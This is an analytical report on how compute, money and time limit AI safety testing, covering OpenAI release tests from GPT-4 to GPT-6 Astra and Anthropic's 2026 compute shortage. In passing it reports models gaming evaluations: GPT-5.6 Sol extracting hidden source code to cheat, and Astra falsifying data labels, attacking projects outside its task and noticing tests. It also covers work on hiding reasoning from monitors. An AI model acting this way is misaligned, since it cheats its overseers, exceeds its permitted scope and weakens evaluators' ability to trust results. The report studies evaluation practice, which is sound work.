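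The real time would be a little longer than the table shows, because the table doesn't account for partly filled rounds. With 100 chips, 2,000 attempts can run at once, so 5,000 attempts need three rounds. The last round is only half full but takes as long as the others, for a total of nearly 17 hours.

| Test | 10 accelerators | 100 accelerators | 1,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens | 1.4 hours | 8 minutes | 3 minutes |
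| 5,000 attempts of 1 million tokens | 5.8 days | 14 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 5,000 attempts of 10 million tokens | 58 days | 5.8 days | 2.3 days |
| 300,000 attempts of 1 million tokens | 347 days | 35 days | 3.5 days |

The number of available chips limits testing when testers are looking for rare behavior. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 attempts, testers need about 300,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Running that many attempts on 100 chips takes five weeks.

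When tasks are long and the fleet is large, the speed of a single attempt limits how quickly testing can finish. An attempt of 10 million tokens takes more than two days, and testers may lose that time if a tool breaks near the end. Running fewer attempts at once on each chip speeds up each attempt but uses the chips less efficiently.

Some tests limit time instead of tokens. MLE-bench gives a model 24 hours on one GPU for each of 75 data-science competitions. A full pass uses 1,800 GPU-hours, so it takes 75 days on one GPU or one day on 75. Using more than 75 GPUs would not shorten it, because each competition would still run for 24 hours.

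### Measured costs and durations

Published figures suggest that most evaluations cost little by the standards of a large AI company.

| Evaluation | Size | Cost or computing |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | 21,730 attempts, 9 models | about $40,000 |
| AISI cyber tasks | One attempt, up to 50 million tokens | about $10 on average, under $60 at most |
| PaperBench | One agent, 20 papers | about $9,500 |
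| MLE-bench | One agent, 75 competitions | about $5,500 |
| RE-Bench | One pass, 7 problems | 56–336 H100-hours |

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on coding, web browsing, science and customer service. Running attempts in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines cut the time from weeks to hours. Each attempt cost less than $2 and used about 115,000 tokens on average, roughly a ninth as many as in the example above. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median cost of about $800 to run one agent on eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks.

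The cyber figures come from AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. AISI worked with Irregular, a company whose own hardest tests cost close to $100 per attempt. An attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens could cost so little because evaluators' token limits usually include the text a model reads as well as the text it writes. Writing 50 million tokens would cost $3,750 at Claude Opus 4.1's price of $75 per million output tokens, and $750 even at a fifth of that price. AISI's models must therefore have been mostly reading, which is much faster than writing, so their attempts probably took far less than the 11.6 days needed to write 50 million tokens.

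PaperBench asks an agent to reproduce the results of 20 research papers. Grading covers 8,316 separate criteria across the papers, but a model does it for about $66 a paper, compared with $400 for the agent's attempt. Repeating the whole evaluation eight times would cost about $75,000. Few university groups could afford that, but Anthropic spent about that much on computing every minute in the third quarter of 2026.

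Durations are harder to find than costs. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) provides a good record, though for a test of ability rather than safety. An agent built on GPT-5 made 10 attempts at each of 361 tasks on a computer. The attempts took 15 hours and 54 minutes, and summarising and judging them brought the total to 17 hours and 33 minutes. An average attempt lasted about 15 minutes and the machines could run 160 at once, so in theory all the attempts should have taken less than six hours. Start-up time, unusually long attempts and empty slots could all have contributed to the gap. Tests planned with a formula like the one above are likely to overrun. The machines that could have caused this delay were ordinary cloud computers running the software the agent used, not AI accelerators.

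METR has no simple cost figure for its time-horizon tests. When the philosopher Toby Ord asked for one, METR explained that its headline results are meant to show the best performance a model can reach regardless of cost. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* notes that companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have given it access and tokens. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says it measures some models late and skips others because its capacity is limited. If companies supply the tokens, METR is probably short of staff time. It had access to GPT-5 four weeks before release, so even a test that needs few chips can occupy evaluators for much longer than a day.

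### Scores rise with the token budget

Giving a model fewer tokens per attempt makes a test quicker and cheaper, but it may also make the model look less dangerous than it is. In AISI's cyber tests with Irregular, success rates rose by about the same amount each time the token limit doubled. Models solved about 8 percent of the tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

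AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports an even larger effect on time horizons. With 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the best models could complete cyber tasks of about 2 hours with 80 percent reliability, and with 50 million this rose to an estimated 14 hours. The 14-hour estimate is less certain because the longest task in AISI's suite, as described earlier in the year, took a skilled person 12 hours. But AISI also has a simulated network attack that would take an expert roughly 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a test with a limit of 10 million would have missed that ability.

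AISI estimates that a model needs millions of tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, and billions for a week's work. If a model wrote just 5 percent of a billion tokens, at 50 tokens a second, the attempt would take nearly 12 days. Using faster chips or dividing the work among several copies of the model could shorten that, but simply buying more of the same chips would not.

Larger token budgets don't help on every test. McFadyen and colleagues compared the budgets evaluators usually report with much larger ones across six models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

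| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

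Extra tokens raised scores on the programming test only a little, partly because its usual budget was already large. HealthBench scores also rose little, even with a budget more than 600 times the usual one. The mathematics result is a rough estimate because it rests on only 12 problems. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying out an attack. If so, short cyber tests could understate what a model can do.

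Testers can save some computing by making fewer attempts. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduced a tool that stops repeating a task once the estimate is precise enough or has settled. On public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned attempts by 57 to 97 percent with almost no change in the scores. Those benchmarks included mathematics and science questions, which are much shorter than a cyberattack. The tool also needs more data when a model succeeds less than 1 percent of the time, so it probably saves least in a search for rare, dangerous behaviour. It can only cancel attempts that have not started, so it saves nothing if a company has enough chips to run all 5,000 attempts at once.

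### The EU's 20 business days

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, comes closest to setting an official minimum testing time. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give their evaluation teams enough time to design or adapt tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of enough time for most systemic risks, which include help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control over a model.

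The 20 days are an example, not a fixed minimum, so a company could argue for a shorter period for a particular risk or method. They also include time for designing and debugging tests. A company can do some of that work on earlier checkpoints, so it could follow the example and still have a testing window of less than four weeks.

The Code also requires signatories to give testers enough computing for long attempts, parallel runs and repeats, and enough staff and engineers to find the bugs and refusals that make a model look weaker than it is. Testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the relevant criminals or other attackers could. Independent outside evaluators should also get adequate time and resources, unless the model is no riskier than one the company has already assessed or the company has searched early and found nobody qualified.

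The European Commission says the Code is voluntary and its safety chapter is relevant only to developers of the most advanced models. Those that don't follow the Code can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying obligations apply from 2 August 2025, with enforcement due to begin a year later. Google first released Gemini 2.5 Pro more than four months before the obligations took effect.

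In many tests, chips would be busy for only a small part of the 20 days. Suppose testers spend five days on elicitation, one on the main run, five on reading transcripts, five on fixes, one on a second run and three on the final analysis. If each run has the 5,000 attempts of the earlier example, 100 accelerators would finish it in 14 hours, which is fast enough for this schedule. With 250, each run would take 5.6 hours, saving a day or so at most over the whole test. With 10, each run would take nearly six days, and the whole test would last about ten days longer. A severe shortage of chips can therefore delay a release or force testers to skip the second run, but a generous supply does little to speed up the work people do.

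### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing

Long-term safety research can use far more computing than most release tests. In July 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported from unnamed sources that the team never came close to this share. Senior managers also routinely refused its requests for "flex" computing, which was extra capacity between quarterly budget meetings. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions.

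Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, publicly supported part of this account when he resigned in May 2024, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five of Kahn's sources said the problem worsened after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, while another said it had existed from the start. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team had received only about 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's computing capacity, on its oldest hardware.

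The promise set no yearly amounts, so it could have meant 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or very little until the fourth year, as one source told Kahn. OpenAI could have used this to defend a slow start, but it disbanded the team after less than a year.

OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions. Altman and Brockman answered Leike's criticism on X. They thanked him, wrote that OpenAI's safety work had to improve as its models became more consequential, and described an approach based on close testing of models in development. Kahn quotes no remarks from them that mention the 20 percent. Holmes reported in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it had moved the team's researchers into its wider research division.

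The Superalignment team's best-known experiment used a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Such research may eventually improve release tests, but it does not show whether a particular new model is safe to release now.

Many release tests also need far less computing than the Superalignment team's plans did. OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, a rough stand-in for the computing it had secured when it made the promise. A fifth of that would be about 20,600, and 1 percent would be about 1,000. With 1,000 H100-equivalents, OpenAI could have run the 5,000-attempt test about 17 times a day. A share far too small for the team's plans could have been ample for many release tests, so the unkept promise is only weak evidence that those tests ran short of chips.

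## How long OpenAI has tested its models, from GPT-4 to GPT-6

Testers need enough time with a model to study it, even if a release test needs few chips. People testing GPT-4 had about six months before OpenAI released it in March 2023. Two years later, people testing the reasoning model o3 told the Financial Times that they had only days.

The two figures don't measure quite the same thing. Testers also had more time with some later models than with o3. The table covers only outside testers because there are few dates for when OpenAI's own staff received a checkpoint. A dash marks missing information.

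| Model | Public release | Outside testers' time before release | Version they tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | About six months | Earlier versions, for at least one group |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | About ten weeks for the first testers | Various snapshots |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | One week for METR | An earlier checkpoint |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | Days, according to the Financial Times | Checkpoints that OpenAI called nearly identical to the final model |
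| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Four weeks for METR | Early checkpoints |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026, after a preview | – | The final checkpoint, for METR (2026) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Three days for one group | A near-final version |
| GPT-6.2 | – | – | – |

With no dates for GPT-6.2, the comparison ends at GPT-6 Astra.

### GPT-4 and GPT-4o

After finishing GPT-4's main training in August 2022, OpenAI spent six months alternating between testing and further training. Outside specialists in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk tried to get harmful help from the model, and OpenAI used what they found to improve it. OpenAI therefore probably had less than six months to test a near-final version.

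The group that later became METR tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers, acquire money and avoid being shut down. The group had only earlier versions of the model, which were bad at this, and OpenAI acknowledged that the released model was better in some relevant ways. Testing one version and releasing another thus predates the complaints of 2025.

GPT-4's long test period turned up problems that a shorter one might have missed. One tester told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Testers in 2022 were still learning how to examine such a model, so a team with ready-made tasks might now find the same abilities in days. Finding an ability that nobody has written a task for could still take months.

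OpenAI recruited more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries for GPT-4o, which can also listen and speak. They worked in four phases from early March to late June 2024. In the first phase, ten people tried an early checkpoint in single-turn conversations. Testers used the full iPhone app only in the last phase. OpenAI released the model's text and image features on 13 May, so about six of the sixteen weeks of testing came after the public could use those features. Some of that work was presumably on the voice features, which OpenAI released later.

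The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its final safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet the May launch date. Staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted the launch was stressful for its teams.

OpenAI tested GPT-4o for sixteen weeks if all of the outside testing counts, ten weeks if the count stops at the launch, and one week if only the final tests count. The one-week figure is closest to the testing window. Comparing it with GPT-4's six months exaggerates the decline in testing time, because the six months include work on early versions.

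### The Financial Times report of April 2025

The Financial Times published its account a few days before OpenAI released o3. Its eight sources were OpenAI employees and outside testers. They had "just days" for evaluations that would normally have taken several months, according to the summary in *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some had less than a week. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that the sources also described less thorough tests, fewer resources and less time to reduce the risks testers found. One person then testing OpenAI's models called the approach reckless and said the company should be getting more cautious.

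The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had cut back on tests in which testers fine-tune a model, or train it further, on material such as specialised biology data to see how dangerous someone could make it. These tests require custom data, outside experts and some computing. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* notes that OpenAI had committed to such tests but had run them only on older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini, a small reasoning model, gave a fine-tuning result only for GPT-4o, so outsiders could not tell how dangerous o3-mini or the earlier o1 might become if fine-tuned.

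A former technical employee said it was bad practice to test one version of a model and release a later one. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints it tested were nearly identical to the final models.

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, defended the shorter tests, saying the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said automation had made its tests more efficient. It also noted that no common standard required fine-tuning tests, and said it followed best practices and was open about its methods.

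Eight sources, some inside the company and some outside, are a lot for an anonymous account. But the summaries give no dates for when any tester received o3, so "days" could mean the whole time between a near-final checkpoint and release, or only the time one group had with the model. OpenAI's claim that the checkpoints were nearly identical is also hard for outsiders to check.

That February, METR received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 only one week before the release, which supports the sources' account. METR published its report on o3 the day OpenAI released the model, and wrote that it had evaluated the model in a relatively short time, using only simple agent software. It expected that more work would have brought out better performance. A short test can therefore make a model look less capable than it is, even if the checkpoint is close to the final version.

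OpenAI did use fine-tuning to test gpt-oss, the open models it released in August 2025. Anyone can fine-tune a downloaded model, so it was especially important to know the worst that could result. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes this work as resource-intensive. It says the company asked outsiders to review its methods rather than repeat the tests because few organisations outside the big developers have the necessary infrastructure and expertise. The review led OpenAI to change its final fine-tuning process, but it took several weeks and would have been hard to fit into the few days that the Financial Times described.

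### From GPT-5 to GPT-5.6

METR had four weeks to test GPT-5, four times as long as it had for GPT-4.5. This matches the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice gives as an example of enough time, although there is no evidence that OpenAI had the Code in mind. METR had time to assess whether GPT-5 was dangerous and whether slightly improved versions might be dangerous before their release. It did not assess GPT-5's potential for misuse or its alignment, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developers intend.

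OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions for the evaluation. METR writes in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the answers made it more confident that its test results were not misleading. Information like this can make a few weeks of testing more useful without requiring more chips.

OpenAI did not repeat all its safety tests for GPT-5's Pro mode, which uses extra computing to work on an answer several times in parallel. It judged the ordinary version's results to be a good enough guide. That saved time, but those results might understate what the Pro mode can do, just as AISI's cyber tests understated what models could do when token budgets were small.

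For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had access to the final checkpoint, so it could test the same version that OpenAI released. It also had a version without the usual safeguards and the model's full written reasoning. METR still could not get a reliable time horizon because the model cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Discarding the attempts with cheating left no data for several of the longest tasks. Even METR's lowest estimate, about 11 hours, had a range of 5 to 40 hours.

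METR then relied partly on benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of others. METR did not say how long it had access to the model, so it is unclear whether more time would have helped. It could presumably have rewritten some of the tasks to make cheating harder, which would mostly require staff time rather than computing power.

OpenAI's contracts may help explain why such dates are missing. Outside testers sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. The published contract excerpts treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, including particular versions and snapshots. Results from an early checkpoint that never becomes public can therefore stay confidential after the final model comes out. METR writes that it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for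 confidential information, and that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on nonpublic information.

### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking. A model at this level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI based the announcement on tests from "the past few days" and expert judgment. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would expand its testing before any release and had told the US government that it planned to delay the release.

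OpenAI released Astra 27 days later, on 3 September. It had confirmed the Critical rating only two days earlier in *Path to Astra* (2026), which said the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to test and strengthen its protections.

Those 27 days may not have been the testing period. OpenAI had started its own tests before 7 August and later trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably, so the version it tested in early August may have differed from the one it released. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company built several alignment tests after training had finished, so it must have had some time with the finished model. But the card doesn't give the date training ended.

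The outside testers studying Astra's alignment had less time. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people or sabotage their work, had three days with a near-final version, and on two of those days it could run large numbers of tests and read the model's reasoning. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence either way, partly because the testing period was short.

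AISI also noted that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. It measured how well Astra could control its written reasoning, an ability that could help a model hide its plans from monitoring software. But AISI couldn't complete tests of how easily people could monitor Astra during longer tasks, so it made no claim about whether Astra would evade monitoring.

The delay gave OpenAI several weeks for extra tests and safeguards, but Apollo's tests still lasted only three days. The dates of Apollo's access are missing, so it may have received the model early in August or just before the release. On 7 August, OpenAI had promised to involve government agencies and safety organisations, and to give outside testers security recommendations for risky experiments. Carrying out these promises could have taken some of the time, but there is no evidence that it did. As of 20 November, METR's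 list of its own evaluations included no report on any GPT-6 model.

### More computing in less time

In three days, Apollo ran one simulated research task 30,000 times. In 10,000 ordinary runs, Astra falsified data labels 17 times (0.17 percent). A test with 100 runs would have had about a 16 percent chance of catching this. In the other 20,000 runs, the instructions explained the harm that false data would do, and Astra falsified nothing.

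Testers of GPT-4 could not have done nearly as much in three days, but Apollo's team could not have read all 30,000 transcripts in that time. Reading them at five minutes each would take one person more than a year of full-time work. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41 percent of samples at one high reasoning setting and 51 percent at the highest. More runs would have measured the rate of misbehaviour more precisely, but the model might still behave differently when it doesn't suspect a test.

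OpenAI's own tests used much more computing. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that get past a model's safeguards on many different requests. (An A100 is an older Nvidia chip with a little under a third of the H100's peak speed.) For Astra, one measured part of the automated jailbreak search took about 200,000 GPU-hours. It isn't clear from these figures whether OpenAI searched Astra less thoroughly, because the Astra figure leaves out some of the work, including the computing used by the attacking models. OpenAI also says its newer attackers find more with the same computing.

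A search that takes 200,000 GPU-hours would keep about 310 A100s busy for 27 days. With 3,100 A100s, the same search could take less than three days if the work could be divided evenly among them. A company can therefore shorten the testing window and still use more computing in it by running more tests at once. For automated searches, this may be an improvement.

It works less well when each step depends on a person's judgment of the last. OpenAI asked Astra to break into a widely used browser without help, under expert supervision, and the model succeeded after 29 hours. The experts then found that the test version lacked some of the public version's protections, so they set Astra to work on the official release, which took another 12 hours.

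Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. In one case, however, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore made a new test from 20 flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it discovered two previously unknown flaws during the test.

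On 22 September, 19 days after releasing Astra, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a set of health tests because it had configured the earlier runs wrongly. The mistake probably had little effect on the decision to release Astra, but a similar one in a test for dangerous abilities could matter a great deal.

When Astra came out, AISI was still running follow-up experiments on the model's behavior in simulated hacking exercises. Astra had attacked open-source projects that were not part of the task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. It often considered that the environment might be fake, and AISI could not yet tell whether it would attack a real project.

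### What explains the shorter tests

Competition is the explanation with the most direct support. The Financial Times' sources said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with companies such as Meta, Google and xAI. The timing of GPT-4o's launch, the day before Google's annual developer conference, is consistent with this. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, also allows the company to relax the safeguards it requires if another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. This provision concerns safeguards, not testing time, but it allows a competitor's release to affect what OpenAI considers safe enough.

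Yet OpenAI delayed Astra while its competitors kept releasing models. Its framework requires strong protections for a model at the Critical level even during development, so the company had a rule to weigh against the pressure to launch. No comparable rule seems to have protected testing time for o3. Under the framework, OpenAI's leaders make the final decision and can reject the internal safety group's advice, subject to oversight by a board committee.

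Automation explains how OpenAI could do more testing in less time, and Heidecke's defence deserves some weight. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broad set of tests and variety of outside testers. But automation inside OpenAI doesn't explain why outsiders should get only a few days. They have their own methods and often need time to adapt them to a new model. After OpenAI had automated much of its own testing, METR and AISI both reported that short access limited what they could learn.

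Some short tests are reasonable because the model is only a small update. METR described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from November 2025, as a "low-risk incremental improvement" on GPT-5, and could rely on its earlier finding that modest improvements to GPT-5 were unlikely to be dangerous in the ways it had studied. Similarly, OpenAI skipped testing the small GPT-6 Luna for Critical biological abilities because the model had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on the easier tests.

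OpenAI now releases such updates often. Its system card for an August update, *GPT-5.6* (2026), distinguishes the August versions of two models from the July versions, which other products still use. If each version needed a month of outside testing, testers would quickly fall behind. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* instead assesses whole companies at intervals that don't depend on release dates.

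But the models with the shortest known tests were major releases. GPT-4.5 was the largest model OpenAI had released, o3 was a major new reasoning model, and Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. If the size of the change determined the length of the tests, these models should have had some of the longest tests.

The evidence that limited computing capacity shortened testing is mostly timing. OpenAI moved chips from research to its image generator in late March 2025, about three weeks before it released o3. The Financial Times' sources mentioned fewer resources for testing, and fine-tuning tests need some chips. But the published summaries don't mention a chip shortage, and the sources gave competition as the reason for the rush. The reported cuts to testing also began before OpenAI moved the chips. OpenAI compressed its tests of GPT-4o in 2024, and METR had only a week with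 GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

The amount of computing also makes a shortage an unlikely cause. The 700,000 GPU-hours for GPT-5.6 equal about 220,000 H100-hours. All the chips available to OpenAI at the end of 2025 could have provided that in about eight minutes. Even if the full search took ten times as much, it would have needed less than an hour and a half of the company's full capacity. A team might still have to wait for chips if its internal computing budget is too small, as the Superalignment team did. Apollo had fast access on only two of its three days, with no explanation of what limited it on the other day.

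## How Anthropic handled the 2026 capacity shortage

OpenAI's safety tests used so few of its chips that a shortage probably didn't shorten them. Anthropic is a harder test of whether shortages affect safety testing, because its sales grew so quickly in 2026 that it rented billions of dollars' worth of chips at short notice. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to publish accounts covering that period.

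Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October, gave results up to the end of June. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added the third quarter a week later. The 2026 figures are unaudited, but they come from the company itself and are more reliable than the press reports behind most estimates of OpenAI's spending.

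### Sales grew faster than chips arrived

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | about $3.4 billion | about $1.40 | –$1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | about $5.6 billion | $2.08 | +$1.0 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 | –$0.6 billion |

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the revenue and operating results for the last two quarters. The first-quarter row shows the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures. Those totals include the compute bill reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

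Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose until the summer of 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculates that the company spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, but only 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Over the year to that quarter, revenue grew almost 15-fold and compute costs grew fourfold. The trend reversed in the third quarter, when compute costs rose by more than 75 percent and revenue by 47 percent.

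These figures understate demand, because revenue doesn't include sales lost when customers run into a usage limit or an outage and give up. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use. Anthropic loses money immediately when it turns away a request from one of these businesses. A subscriber who reaches a limit has already paid for the month, so limiting subscribers and free users first is cheaper in a shortage.

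Anthropic's shortage was part of a global one. Sevilla estimated for Epoch AI that the world's supply of tokens was growing three- to fourfold a year and demand about tenfold. If supply and demand were equal in January and supply grew 3.5-fold a year, supply would cover about 59 percent of demand by July and 35 percent by the next January. A gap this wide would lead companies to raise prices, tighten usage limits or move chips from research to serving.

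Moving research chips to serving users would help only for a while. A company that starts with half its chips on research could double its serving capacity by moving all of them, but it would have none left for research. At the same growth rates, demand would outgrow the extra capacity in about eight months.

Estimates like these are very uncertain. Nobody can observe demand directly, so analysts have to infer it from measures such as revenue and usage, which prices and shortages have already affected. A token from a large model also takes far more computing than one from a small model. Supply growth depends on the kind of work too, and Li found it was fastest for agents.

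A growth rate measured during a boom may not last, either. Anthropic's revenue grew 144 percent in the second quarter, which would be about 36-fold growth if sustained for a year. It grew 47 percent in the third quarter, which would be less than fivefold over a year. That slower pace is close to the estimated growth in token supply, which suggests but does not prove that a shortage of chips alone caused the slowdown.

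Weaker demand explains the slowdown at least as well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes it to a period when Anthropic's models were less competitive. He writes that people disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, that OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and that some observers think AI use slows in summer. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that discounts and lower prices on new model versions also cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the two quarters. A company with far too few chips would normally raise prices, as Z.ai and DeepSeek did. The price cuts suggest that Anthropic's chip shortage had eased by then, or that competition pushed it to cut prices anyway.

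### Why more money did not bring chips sooner

Anthropic began expanding well before the boom. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, it announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt for this programme and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth.

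The financing has two parts, one for chips and one for data centres. For the chips, a company created for the deal borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments cover the interest and repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover some of their money from the equipment, and the chip designer Broadcom covers part of the remaining loss. For the data centres, five developers have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. The infrastructure company Fluidstack rents these buildings and supplies the space to Anthropic, and Google covers part of the lenders' risk.

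The arrangement works because lenders trust Broadcom and Google more than a young company with a short record of profits. Investors accepted 5.75 percent interest on most of the TPU debt that Broadcom supports, but wanted 8.5 percent on the part it doesn't. (The second group also gets repaid later, so not all of the difference is due to Broadcom.)

None of this made the equipment arrive quickly. The lenders release the TPU money in about 16 stages as the racks are delivered, and expected to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. The data centres also depend on power connections, permits and construction. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from roughly $9 billion at the start of 2026 to more than $47 billion by May. No one can build data centres nearly that fast, even with cheap loans.

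### SpaceX and short-term compute

Anthropic therefore needed chips that were already installed. Between May and October 2026, it made a series of deals with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). The chips are Nvidia GPUs that SpaceX owns. SpaceX also owns SpaceXAI, so Anthropic was renting from a competitor's parent company, as Google did that summer.

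Unless the price is extraordinarily high, most of the computing in these deals must come from chips that SpaceX installed after 2025 or has yet to install. Spread over about three and a half years, $120.5 billion is more than $30 billion a year. SpaceXAI had about 615,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and renting all of them at $2 an hour each would cost less than $11 billion a year. The "up to" wording also means that Anthropic may not end up using the full amount.

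In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, about half of its compute bill. It is unclear how much of this went to SpaceX, since contracts that run to 2029 may not count as short-term.

The short-term renting probably began before the third quarter. Without the $5.0 billion in short-term rentals, the third-quarter bill would have been about $4.9 billion, less than the second quarter's total of $5.6 billion. Unless Anthropic's spending under long contracts fell, at least $700 million of the second-quarter bill must also have been short-term.

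Anthropic said this capacity costs "significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals. A premium of about 50 percent would explain the whole fall in revenue per dollar of compute. At that premium, the same chips would have cost $3.3 billion under long contracts, and the quarter's compute bill would have been $8.2 billion instead of $9.9 billion. Revenue per dollar of compute would have been $2.07, almost the same as in the second quarter. A 50 percent premium would also mean that about half of Anthropic's compute spending bought only about 40 percent of its capacity.

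The true premium could well be lower. The price cuts and discounts account for part of the fall in revenue per dollar, which would have been about $1.78 without them. Some of the extra chips may also have gone to research, which brings in no revenue at first.

Anthropic attributed its third-quarter operating loss mainly to the short-term compute and to $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. The operating result worsened by $1.5 billion from the second quarter, so if that quarter had no similar donation charge, the donations alone would explain more than the whole change, although headlines concentrated on the compute. Nolan reports that adjusted profit, which excludes the donation charges and share-based pay, rose slightly, while the adjusted margin fell from 19 to 15 percent. On that adjusted basis, the expensive compute reduced Anthropic's margin but did not cause a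 loss.

### How contracts affect the decision to release a model

Short-term and long-term contracts put different kinds of pressure on a company deciding whether to keep testing. If the company rents 100,000 chips at an ordinary rate of $2 an hour each, three more weeks of tests could cost as little as $10 million, because it can use the chips for experiments in the meantime.

Suppose Anthropic has instead rented the same number of chips at short notice for a launch, at $3 per chip-hour. It would have agreed to that price only if it expected serving the model to be worth at least that much. If experiments are worth only $1.80 per chip-hour, waiting costs at least $1.20 for each chip-hour, or about $60 million over the three weeks. The pressure comes from the value of the launch, which also justified the high rent.

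If Anthropic has not yet signed the rental contract, though, it can start the rental three weeks later and avoid paying for idle chips. It would still lose whatever profit the model would have earned. A company short of capacity can therefore protect its testing window by finishing the tests before it commits to a start date for an expensive rental. That is hard when other buyers are waiting for the same chips.

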